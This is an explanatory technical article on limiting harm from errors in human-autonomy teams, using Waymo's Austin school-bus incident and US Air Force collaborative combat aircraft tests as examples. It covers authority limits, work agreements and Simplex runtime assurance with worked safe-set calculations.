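# Limiting the harm from autonomous-system errors in human-autonomy teams

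## Human-autonomy teams and the ways to limit harm from error

A human-autonomy team is a group of people and autonomous systems that depend on each other to do a shared task. An autonomous system here means a machine that people have given limited authority to decide and act in the physical world, such as an uncrewed aircraft or a driverless car. Both the machines and the people make mistakes, and engineers have several methods for keeping those mistakes from causing injuries or crashes. Some methods restrict in advance what the machine may do. Others catch a bad command, or a situation the machine cannot handle, in time to respond.

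Mutual dependence separates a team from a person with a tool. According to Neogi, Graydon and colleagues in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a machine counts as a teammate only if it carries out its role with some independence and the other members improve the work or are essential to it.

In early October 2026, the pilot of a US Air Force F-22 fighter directed an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, in flight. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot issued high-level tactical directives, and the autonomy software on the uncrewed jet carried them out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot therefore did not have to fly both aircraft at once. Weapons come under a stricter rule. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat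 Aircraft program*, only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, though the aircraft can then work through the firing sequence by itself, within parameters that the pilot defines.

The civil example is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. When a car's software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a question to remote assistance staff, who give information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these staff do not watch the cars continuously and that the software can use or reject what they tell it. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, which is too few to supervise every car constantly. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that safety practices vary widely across the industry.

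Engineers often describe human-autonomy teams by where the person stands relative to the machine's decision loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) distinguishes three positions. A human in the loop must approve every action, a human on the loop supervises and guides while the machine acts, and a human out of the loop may give some initial guidance and then leaves the machine to act alone. One team can include several of these positions. The F-22 pilot is on the loop for manoeuvres, and the human operator is in the loop for weapons. Waymo's staff are out of the loop until a question arrives.

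### Error, hazard and harm

An error is a wrong output or action by any member of the team, human or machine. A hazard is a situation from which harm can follow. Harm is death, injury or damage. People tend to treat these as the same thing, which causes a lot of confusion about safety.

An incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026 shows the difference between error, hazard and harm. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped and sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The wrong answer was an error, and the car moving past while children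 boarded was a hazard, but there was no crash and so no harm.

It is hard to blame this error on the software or the person alone. The software correctly stopped and flagged the situation as uncertain. The person then gave the wrong answer, and the software did not reject it, although it could have. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off.

Harm also varies in severity. Hobbs and Li reproduce the US military's severity scale, which runs from "catastrophic" (death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million) to "negligible" (an injury that causes no lost workday or a loss under $100,000). The harm from the agent's "No" could have fallen anywhere on that scale, depending on where a child was walking.

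Four more terms describe how people come to believe that a system is safe. The definitions here follow *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022). Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. Validation determines whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it. If software passes every test of the requirement "stop for any bus with its stop arms out", verification has succeeded. But if some local buses load children with lights flashing and no arm out, validation has failed, because the requirement was wrong. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system works as intended and that its designers have its hazards under control. Certification determines whether a system conforms to the criteria for its class.

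A certificate is useful only to the extent that its criteria fit the machine. Neogi and colleagues note that US airworthiness rules implicitly treat the aircraft as a tool for which the pilot is responsible. That assumption holds less well for a machine teammate, because the software may have the authority to act while a person answers for the outcome. That person then has to monitor the software in addition to doing their original job.

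### Why preventing errors is not enough

The obvious way to avoid harm is to build systems that do not err. Commercial aviation requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues put at about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody knows a general way to hold neural networks to the same standard.

Verification checks an implementation against a specification. This is difficult for neural networks partly because they have no explicit design that an engineer derived from a specification, as Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) point out in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. Developers also keep retraining their networks, which leaves no record of changes that a verifier could inspect. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge some progress on provably safe networks but say that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees.

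An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is supposed to operate, such as certain streets in certain weather. Specifying the whole domain and testing everything inside it is difficult because autonomous systems work in places that lack clear boundaries, can change abruptly and may contain adversaries (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020, *Assured Autonomy*). Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, call validating these domains an open research question.

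A known error can persist even after a fix is deployed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after reports that its cars were passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator did so because most of the reported incidents came after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. The Austin incident also came after that date, and it involved a person's wrong answer.

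Removing people from the team would prevent their errors, but it would also remove their ability to rescue situations that no designer foresaw. People do err, especially under load. Larwood and colleagues cite an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency in December 2023 and missed a chance to land earlier because the air traffic controller had a complex, heavy workload. But Neogi and colleagues report on major incidents in which pilots headed off a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. These figures cover only incidents that ended well, so they don't show how often pilots fail.

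Putting people and machines together also creates failures of its own. Larwood and colleagues model the team as two decision loops, one human and one machine, that may run at different speeds. In their hypothetical example, software recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. Each recommendation might be sensible given the latest data, but if the sequence keeps changing faster than the controller can take it in, the advice is useless. The controller may start to ignore it, or to accept it without understanding it. Improving only the software or only the controller would not obviously help.

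### A model of the rate of harm

If some errors will always get through, the natural question is what happens to them next. A simple model is enough to organise most of the answers. Let λ be the rate at which errors occur. Let d be the chance that someone or something detects an error in time to act, and r the chance that recovery then works. An error leads to harm in this model if nobody catches it, which has probability 1 − d, or if somebody catches it and the recovery fails, which has probability d × (1 − r). These add up to 1 − d × r, so:

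rate of harm = λ × (1 − d × r)

Suppose an autonomous system makes one error per 1,000 hours, with d = 0.99 and r = 0.95. Then d × r is 0.9405, so the remaining 5.95% of errors cause harm, which is about one harmful event per 16,800 hours.

This sounds rare. But a hundred vehicles running day and night accumulate 16,800 hours in exactly one week. And of the 5.95% that gets through, undetected errors make up only 1 percentage point. The other 4.95 points come from errors that somebody caught and then failed to fix. The weaker safeguard dominates, and this determines where extra effort pays:

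| Change to the example | Hours between harmful events |
|---|---|
| None | 16,800 |
| Perfect detection (d = 1) | 20,000 |
| Half as many errors | 33,600 |
| Better recovery (r = 0.99) | 50,300 |

A perfect detector reduces harm surprisingly little here. The model also shows that the aviation target is far off. To get from one error per 1,000 hours to one harmful event per billion hours, the safeguards could let through only one error in a million.

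Severity is a separate factor outside the formula. Multiplying the rate of harm by the average severity gives the expected loss per hour. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses essentially this structure, multiplying the probability of failure by the probability that a failure leads to harm and by the expected severity of the harm. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, as summarised in *SAFARI* (2026), similarly has separate ratings for severity, exposure (how likely a vehicle is to meet a given situation) and controllability (whether the driver or others at risk can avoid harm by reacting in time).

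The numbers should be treated with caution. *R-BED* (2026), which builds on Srivastava and Sah's formula, states that it is not a validated model for forecasting losses, and neither is the version here. It is also pessimistic in that it counts every error that gets past the safeguards as harm, although one such error in Austin hurt nobody.

The model is useful for showing which number each family of methods is meant to change. Limits on authority mainly reduce exposure and severity. The Air Force fired its missile at a digital target in secluded airspace, so an error could hurt far fewer people, even though the software was no more accurate. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told Congress some of its US staff can, in rare circumstances, prompt a stopped car to move a short distance out of a travel lane at 2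 mph. Collision energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 2 mph carries about 300 times less of it than the same car at 35 mph, the limit on the Austin street. A mistaken prompt could still hurt someone, but the injury would probably be much less severe.

Uncertainty monitoring raises d. In tests on vision-based aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that different types of monitor caught largely different problems, so combining them improved safety by nearly the sum of their separate gains. However, running more monitors reduced availability, because the system spent more time not using its own output.

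Backup control and graceful degradation raise r, the recovery term. A backup controller is a simpler, better-verified controller that takes over when the usual one, human or machine, is about to make the system unsafe. Checking and changing commands in this way during operation is called runtime assurance. Graceful degradation means losing function in planned steps that keep risk acceptable, instead of failing all at once. The plan has to cover the people as well. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) argues that it must specify how authority passes during a failure, including who stabilises the system, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what to do next. Referral to a person can help with either detection or recovery. In Austin, the car detected the problem through its own uncertainty, but the team failed at recovery, which was the agent's role.

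In practice λ, d and r are not independent, so measuring them separately and multiplying can mislead. Making a monitor more sensitive should raise d, but it also causes more nuisance activations, in which a safeguard intervenes unnecessarily. Hobbs and Li note that too many of these can lead people to switch the system off, after which it contributes nothing to d. Adversaries can also affect several terms together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same product of detection and recovery for software agents in finance, and observes that a capable attacker suppresses logs and tries to act before the repair is complete, so the product falls just when the stakes rise. A single fault can also defeat several safeguards at once.

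Terrosi and colleagues showed that improving an autonomous system can make its safety monitor less effective. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, with and without a separate safety monitor that used laser ranging to trigger emergency braking. In heavier vehicle traffic without the monitor, one early version crashed 0.69 times per kilometre and the final version 0.51 times. The monitor prevented 75% of the early version's crashes but 60% of the final version's. With the monitor on, the final version therefore crashed more often than the early one, at 0.204 times per kilometre compared with 0.173.

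The monitor's success rate fell because training had removed many of the mistakes it was good at catching, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes were hard to catch. The drivers were very immature, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, but make no claim about how common it is on real roads. Even so, it shows that a success rate measured once may not hold after further training. A developer who measured the rate on the early version of the driver and reused it for the final one would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all the traffic conditions.

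## Limits on authority set before the mission

A limit on authority can prevent a mistake without anyone having to predict or detect it, whereas the emergency-braking monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested had to catch each mistake as it happened. For example, a drone that carries no live weapon cannot fire one by mistake. Designers and commanders therefore set many limits before an autonomous system starts work. Some are nearly impossible for the system to break, but others are weaker than they look because they depend on the same fallible software they are supposed to restrain.

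### Limits on place, speed, force and time

The designer sets the widest limit, the operational design domain. For a driverless car, this might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, without snow. The designer has no evidence that the car works outside those conditions. An operator or commander can narrow the limits for a particular trip or mission but should not be able to widen them, because an urgent need for a drone does not make it able to fly in icy weather.

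Regulators also set limits. In December 2026 the US Air Force flew four uncrewed jets roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for an exercise. The Federal Aviation Administration restricts where and when even military uncrewed aircraft may fly, so the Air Force would have needed clearances first, according to *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026).

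A geofence is a boundary, stored as map coordinates, that a vehicle may not cross. Planners have to leave a margin inside it, because an aircraft cannot turn on the spot. In a level turn the radius is:

R = v² / (g × tan φ)

Here v is the speed, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the bank angle. A jet flying at 200 m/s and banking at 60 degrees has a turn radius of about 2.35 km. Two seconds of delay add 400 m, and navigation error might add another 250 m. The jet therefore has to start turning 3 km before the fence, whether a pilot or a software filter commands the turn.

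In a square test range 20 km on a side, that 3 km margin along every edge leaves only 49% of the area for normal flight. A speed limit of 100 metres per second reduces the geofence's margin to about 1 km, which leaves 80% of the area.

The right speed limit also depends on how far away the robot can detect obstacles. Suppose a ground robot takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². At a speed of v m/s, it needs 0.5v + v²/8 metres to stop. If it can detect obstacles 20 m ahead, it can safely travel at up to 10.8 m/s. If fog halves the detection distance, the maximum safe speed falls to 7.2 m/s. A fixed limit of 10 m/s would therefore be fine on a clear day but too high in fog. Varying the limit with the fog works only if the robot can measure the fog.

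Physical limits are the most dependable way to restrict an autonomous system's use of force. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* describes how US engineers flew their uncrewed jets with inert weapons before any live firing, which let them study handling and weapon separation. A software error might still have dropped an inert missile on somebody, but it could not have made the missile explode.

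An expiring permission limits how long an autonomous system can act on it. Suppose a commander authorises a drone to search an area and later wants to stop it. Cancelling the permission requires a working radio link, but the problem that made the commander want to stop the drone may also have cut the link. If the permission lapses unless the commander's station keeps renewing it, it can end without a link, because the drone needs only an onboard clock to time the expiry.

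Choosing how long the permission should last is difficult. Suppose the station sends a renewal every 10 seconds and one in ten is lost at random. A 30-second permission lapses when three renewals in a row fail, which would happen by accident about once every three hours. A 60-second permission would lapse by accident only once in about 3,000 hours, but a jet at 200 metres per second can travel 12 km before the permission expires. Real links are probably worse, because jamming and terrain block many messages in a row.

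### Work agreements

Some instructions can't be expressed as a numerical setting. A commander may want a drone to report anything hostile, or to stay away from a village unless told otherwise. A work agreement puts such an instruction into a form that software can check. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) at the Dutch research organisation TNO built a software layer that adds these agreements to an existing autonomous system.

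An agreement specifies which party owes a duty, which party can demand it, what condition brings it into force, and what the duty requires (an obligation) or forbids (a prohibition). An action is permitted if nothing forbids it.

One party proposes the agreement and the other accepts or rejects it. An accepted agreement stays inactive until its condition comes true. The machine then satisfies the agreement by acting before a deadline or violates it by failing to. Without a deadline, a machine could put off an obligation forever and never technically violate it. Either party can usually cancel the agreement, unless a higher rule prevents this.

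Letting a machine reject ordinary orders makes sense because the machine may have information that the person lacks. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a drone with a low battery that receives an order to return to the command post. The drone is more useful if it reports the problem than if it tries and fails. This flexibility makes less sense for a safety prohibition, and an engineer can instead configure fixed agreements in advance.

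The developer then connects the rule to the machine's code through what van Diggelen and colleagues call a semantic anchor. In their simplest example, a program makes a vehicle repeatedly turn left, turn right and go straight. To let people forbid left turns, the developer adds a variable that records whether they are permitted and makes the program check it before each left turn. The anchor implements the agreement "left turns prohibited" by setting the variable to false.

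In their second example, the vehicle has no such variable, only a map that scores how desirable each position is, and the anchor gives positions on the left a low score. This limit is weaker than it looks, because other gains can outweigh a low score. If crossing a forbidden area loses 10 points and following a suspicious vehicle through it earns 15, the planner will cross. A real prohibition has to remove the forbidden positions from the planner's options.

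Here is a short military example, in which a surveillance drone, UAV 3, helps to protect a small base near a village.

| Part of the rule | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | UAV 3 | UAV 3 |
| Who can demand it | Base commander | Base commander |
| Type | Forbidden | Obliged |
| Action | Fly over the village or within 500 m of it | Start following the vehicle within 10 seconds and send video |
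| Condition | Until 18:00 | The drone's classifier rates a vehicle as hostile with a score of at least 0.8 |

Whenever the drone's planner proposes a route, a checking program finds the rules that apply to UAV 3, evaluates their conditions and compares the route with those rules. It blocks any route that breaks an active prohibition and flags any obligation the route would leave unmet.

At 15:00, a vehicle on an open road 4 km from the village scores 0.91, and Rule B becomes active. The route for following the vehicle stays far from the village, so Rule A does not prevent this. The drone follows the vehicle and sends video.

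When the vehicle enters the village, Rule B requires the drone to follow it and Rule A forbids this. Van Diggelen and colleagues want a drone with conflicting orders to discuss the problem with a person when it is uncertain what to do, but they give no method for ranking the orders. The drone needs a default while it waits for the answer. Here it should probably obey Rule A, holding 500 m from the village and keeping its camera on it. The vehicle may get away, but the commander can still send the drone in later and could not undo a flight over the village.

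Suppose somebody jams satellite navigation. The drone estimates that it is 700 m from the village, but the estimate could be wrong by 900 m. A naive check compares 700 m with the 500 m minimum and allows the flight. A careful check can return true, false or unknown, and treats "unknown" as a reason to move away.

Prohibitions should not always override obligations. For example, a drone that is obliged to warn soldiers of an attack but prohibited from using its radio should arguably use the radio anyway. Designers could rank rules by who issued them, how specific they are, or how bad a violation would be, but these rankings can conflict.

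It is better to find conflicts between rules before the mission. A computer can easily check all 780 pairs in a set of 40 rules, but rules can conflict as a group even when every pair is compatible. A drone might have to get home by 18:00, avoid the village to the west and avoid the firing range to the east. If its only routes home pass over the village or the range, it can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

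Van Diggelen and colleagues tried their agreement mechanism on a simulated swarm of surveillance drones. The prototype shows that software can pass such rules between a person and several machines, but it provides no evidence about how often real drones would break them.

### A hierarchy that limits every node

Rules A and B allow UAV 3 to do anything they don't mention. By contrast, a hierarchical architecture for human-machine teams published in 2022 gives each node, whether a person or software, a list of actions it may take without asking the node above it, and prohibits all other actions. The architecture adapts 4D/RCS, an older reference design for uncrewed military vehicles.

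The hierarchy has five levels, from top to bottom: a human team leader, the interface the leader uses, a manager that allocates tasks and resources, managers for the individual tasks, and the resources, such as vehicles or workers. Every node below the leader reports to exactly one node on the level above, so an inquiry can trace who or what authorised an action.

A node that receives a task first checks that the task is within its authority. It then works out several plans, predicts the consequences of each and ranks them. Before acting, it checks the best plan against its limits. If that plan fails the check, the node tries the next one. If every plan fails, the node puts its part of the system into a fail-safe mode and informs its superior, which reconsiders the problem with its own, wider authority. If two task managers need the same drone at the same time, neither may take it from the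 other. The question goes up to the allocation manager, and it reaches the human leader only if the allocation manager cannot settle it.

Machine learning can help with most of this, including the predictions and the ranking. The final check is supposed to remain deterministic, so that the node cannot act beyond fixed limits, whatever a learned component suggests. This is the most attractive part of the design, because an engineer can test a small, fixed check far more thoroughly than a large neural network.

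The 2022 work showed on paper how to assign authority this way in three applications: identifying targets for a pilot about to release a weapon, a robot caring for an elderly person at home, and a planetary rover that astronauts visit occasionally. The home robot, for instance, may offer medication but not force anyone to take it, and it alerts a medical professional after several refusals. Researchers had previously run 4D/RCS with learning components on ground vehicles in rough terrain, so the underlying hierarchy has worked on real machines. But the 2022 architecture for teams remained a proposal, with no working system or trial to show whether the right questions would reach the leader at a manageable rate.

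The proposal also acknowledges gaps. Limits on nodes near the bottom can be technical, such as a maximum speed. Limits near the top involve whether an action is reasonable, which is a legal and social judgement that nobody knows how to turn into a deterministic test. Safety therefore depends heavily on the person who specifies which actions need referral. The final check also relies on predicted consequences, so a node with a wrong model of the world can approve a harmful action that appears to be within its limits.

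### The 2026 Collaborative Combat Aircraft tests

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. The two designs so far are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Their 2026 tests are among the best-publicised examples of a military dividing authority between people and autonomous aircraft.

The Air Force expanded that authority gradually. In February, the YFQ-42A carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026). Before the first live missile shot, the test team flew inert weapons and then checked in simulation that the aircraft executed the operator's weapon commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force. In July, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*).

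Over the summer, crewed fighters flew next to both types, but D'Urso notes they did not control them. In October, the F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. The Air Force had prepared for this with a different drone, the MQ-20, which an F-22 pilot commanded through a tablet in the cockpit (TWZ, *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*).

In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several of the jets in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By December 1, the YFQ-42A had fired its own AIM-120 at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

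Officials have said clearly that people set the goals and the software works out how to fly the aircraft. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) proposes much the same split for military teams in general. Expressed as a work agreement, the weapons rule is that the aircraft may not release a weapon unless a human operator orders it to. DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's wider policy on autonomy in weapons, takes precedence over any such program rule.

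This rule is well chosen because its condition is easy for a machine to recognise. The software has to establish that it has received a genuine order from an authorised person. The operator still judges whether the target is hostile, and can get it wrong.

Public statements about the October flight do not make clear which directives the pilot could give, which of them the software could decline, or how long a directive stayed in force if the radio link failed. It is also unclear how many aircraft one person will eventually manage. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports suggested ratios ranging from three to eight per crewed fighter. It also quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, who warned that connecting everything could swamp people with data.

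The tests show that the division of authority can work with one pilot, one aircraft and a simulated fight, but they provide little evidence about a crowded battle. A rule that reserves a decision for a person also depends on the equipment that carries the decision to the aircraft. The exercise in Florida is meant to be the first live test of the whole chain. Trevithick and Altman report that an officer preparing for it listed some basic open questions, including "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?"

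### Where advance limits fail

A rule can constrain a machine only if the machine can detect the condition that triggers it. Software can read a clock, a speed sensor or an authenticated message quite reliably. It is much worse at recognising a hostile vehicle or a civilian, which usually takes a learned classifier. Suppose a rule forbids a ground robot from driving within 50 m of civilians, and its detector misses 3% of them. In 1,000 encounters in which the robot would otherwise drive too close, it breaks the rule about 30 times. The log shows none of these violations because the software recorded each time that nobody was there, so a clean log can mean either that the robot kept its distance or that its detector missed people.

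A further difficulty is that a semantic anchor must attach to something in the machine, such as the variable for left turns, but a neural network spreads its representation of a village over many elements. Van Diggelen and colleagues regarded the question of how to anchor a rule to such a representation as open. A designer can instead enforce the rule outside the network, for example with map coordinates, but the rule then protects those coordinates rather than the village itself.

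This matters when circumstances change. Suppose the villagers hold a market in a field 2 km away. Rule A allows UAV 3 to fly low over the crowd, although any soldier who knew why the rule existed would keep away. Adding markets to the rule would fix this case, but not others that nobody foresaw. The architecture from 2022 does somewhat better, since a node has to refer any action that is not on its list. But the list might well include "fly low over open fields", which was harmless when somebody wrote it.

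Tight limits also make the system less useful. They shrink the area in which it can fly, and every action the machine may not take alone becomes either a lost opportunity or a question for a person. If each uncrewed jet refers one decision to the pilot every four minutes during combat, a pilot with three jets gets a question every 80 seconds, and a pilot with eight gets one every 30 seconds. That pressure gives commanders an incentive to loosen the limits.

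The best reply to these objections is that a narrow scope makes the remaining behaviour testable. A developer who wants a car to handle five kinds of weather, four light conditions, ten road types and six levels of traffic has 1,200 combinations to test. At 100 hours each, ten cars driving ten hours a day would need more than three years. If the developer restricts the car to dry weather, daylight and two road types, 12 combinations remain, and the same cars can cover them in 12 days. Any failures are also easier to study because fewer conditions vary.

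This is a strong argument for starting small, and it addresses part of the worry about unforeseen cases, since fewer strange things happen on two types of road in dry daylight. Starting small does not help with cases that the developer's categories leave out, such as a street full of people in costume. The test results also apply only inside the car's domain, and the weather can change halfway through a trip, so a car that has passed all of its tests on dry roads still needs a way to detect rain and somewhere safe to stop.

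## Safe sets and switching to a backup controller

Runtime assurance checks commands while a system is operating and changes those that would make the system unsafe. It can bring a car to a safe stop when rain starts, which a limit set before the trip cannot do. The oldest form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers introduced in the 1990s so that they could try new control software on a running system without endangering it.

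### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has two controllers. The primary controller normally commands the vehicle and may be very capable, but nobody has proved that it is safe. The backup controller is simpler and better verified, and might do nothing except brake in a straight line. A monitor tracks the vehicle's state and the primary controller's commands, and a switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the motors.

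A typical system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the vehicle would reach by following this command for a short time, often one control cycle.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe from that predicted state.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup controller takes over immediately, while the vehicle is still in a state that it can handle.

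The check in step 3 tests only whether the brakes could still prevent a crash. If they could, the monitor would not intervene, even if the car were heading away from its destination or swerving pointlessly around an empty car park.

These steps don't depend on how the primary controller works, so it can be a person or a neural network. On the F-16 fighter, the pilot is the primary controller, and an automatic system pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using large general-purpose AI models as the primary controller. The paper describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the model can propose any command, but its commands take effect only while the safety conditions hold.

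Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers can therefore retrain the primary controller without redoing the safety proof. A proper Simplex guarantee covers every mistake the primary controller could make, provided that the real vehicle behaves like the mathematical model. Where the two differ, the quality of the primary controller matters again. The safety monitor in the driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues came with no guarantee. Its success depended on which mistakes the driver happened to make, and further training of the driver made the monitor less effective.

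The two controllers also need some protection from each other, because one software crash could otherwise disable both. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, split a single chip into two isolated virtual computers, one running a neural network under Linux and the other running the monitor and the backup controller. They used this setup to balance an upside-down pendulum, which needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. The network's commands took from 0.3 to just under 4 milliseconds to arrive, so the monitor also checked that a new one was there.

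### Constraint sets and safe sets

The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety limit at this moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 m from the lead aircraft. A wingman who is 31 m away and closing fast is still in the constraint set, even if no manoeuvre could now prevent a violation. The safe set contains only the states from which the system can avoid ever breaking a limit, so it leaves such states out.

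The difference is easiest to calculate for a vehicle driving straight at a wall. The wall is at x = 0, the vehicle's position x is negative, and v is the vehicle's speed towards the wall. The vehicle can speed up or brake at no more than 1 m/s². The constraint set is every state in which the vehicle has not passed through the wall.

Braking from speed v takes v²/2 metres, and the vehicle has −x metres available. It can stop in time if v²/2 is no more than −x. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives a single number to check:

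h = −2x − v²

A vehicle moving towards the wall is safe if h is zero or more. A vehicle that is standing still or moving away is safe anywhere on its side of the wall. At x = −8, the highest safe speed is 4 m/s. A vehicle travelling at 5 m/s there has not yet broken any limit, but it will hit the wall at 3 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

A set is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. The safe set here is forward invariant under full braking. For example, a vehicle at x = −8 moving at 4 m/s has h = 0. After two seconds of full braking, it is at x = −2 moving at 2 m/s, and h is still 0. It stays on the edge of the safe set until it stops at the wall. Forward invariance depends on both the vehicle and the controller. With a backup controller that brakes half as hard, the highest safe speed at x = −8 would be 2.8 m/s.

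Suppose the primary controller is broken and always commands full acceleration. Starting from rest at x = −8, the vehicle would hit the wall at 4 m/s. With a Simplex monitor, the vehicle accelerates until x = −4, where h reaches 0, and the backup controller brakes for the remaining half of the distance.

Real brakes take time to act. If the vehicle holds a steady speed for half a second before they do, it travels an extra 0.5v metres, and the condition at x = −8 becomes 0.5v + v²/2 ≤ 8. The speed estimate may also be wrong, and a faulty primary controller could still be accelerating the vehicle during the delay.

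| What the monitor allows for | Highest permitted speed reading at x = −8 |
|---|---|
| Perfect measurement and instant braking | 4.00 m/s |
| Half a second at steady speed before braking | 3.53 m/s |
| The same delay, and a speed reading that may be 0.2 m/s too low | 3.33 m/s |
| The same delay and error, with full acceleration during the delay | 2.86 m/s |

These allowances are modest, but together they reduce the permitted speed by more than a quarter. Such reductions are usual with this method because every uncertainty shrinks the region in which the primary controller may operate.

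### Checking the safe set in advance or in flight

In the wall example, a formula describes the whole safe set, so the onboard computer only has to evaluate h. Most vehicles have no such formula. Engineers can instead compute a map of the safe set beforehand, but the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. Dividing position and speed into 100 steps each gives 10,000 combinations. A drone moving in three dimensions has at least six variables, which gives a trillion. Shortcuts tend to produce a safe set much smaller than the true one, so the backup controller takes over too early.

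The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre on board, starting from the state the vehicle is about to enter. At x = −8 and 3 m/s, the simulated vehicle stops 3.5 m short of the wall, so the monitor accepts the state. At the same position and 5 m/s, it reaches the wall after two seconds, so the monitor rejects the state.

The vehicle must stay safe after the simulation ends, so engineers pick a backup set, a small group of states that they know to be safe indefinitely. For a car, this could be a standstill in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it might fly in circles at a safe height. The monitor accepts a state if the simulated manoeuvre from it breaks no limit on the way and ends in the backup set.

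Simulation handles change better than a precomputed map. If a new obstacle appears, the computer adds it to the next simulation, whereas the map might take hours to update. However, errors in the model build up as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. The computer also checks only a series of points along the path. At 20 m/s, points half a second apart are 10 m from each other, so the computer could miss a fence between them.

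The backup controller may fail to find a safe manoeuvre in time. Hobbs and colleagues note that the vehicle can then follow the last manoeuvre that passed the check, because it already leads to the backup set. Even the backup planner can therefore be an unverified neural network, as long as the program checking its plans is sound.

The switching rule itself is simple in both versions. With a precomputed safe set, the primary controller keeps control while h is above a small margin, and the backup controller takes over when h falls to that margin. With simulation, the backup controller takes over when the simulated manoeuvre comes too close to a limit or no longer ends well inside the backup set. (Two of the formulas that Hobbs and colleagues print for these conditions have the inequalities the wrong way round, but their text and algorithms are clear.)

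### Handing control back

An unlatched system returns control to the primary controller as soon as the danger condition clears. A latched system stays with the backup controller until a separate condition is met, such as reaching a particular state or getting permission from a person.

Unlatched switching interferes less, but it can cause chattering. If the broken controller in the wall example keeps commanding full acceleration, the vehicle brakes, crosses back over the switching margin, accelerates and brakes again, perhaps ten times a second. This wears out the motors and would be very uncomfortable for a passenger. One solution is to use a filter that adjusts the command slightly instead of replacing it.

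Another answer is to make the return condition stricter than the takeover condition. For their pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe set. The backup controller took over at 1 and gave control back only at 0.1. They also tried the architecture on a small commercial rover, which made an emergency stop when it got too close to an obstacle. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again.

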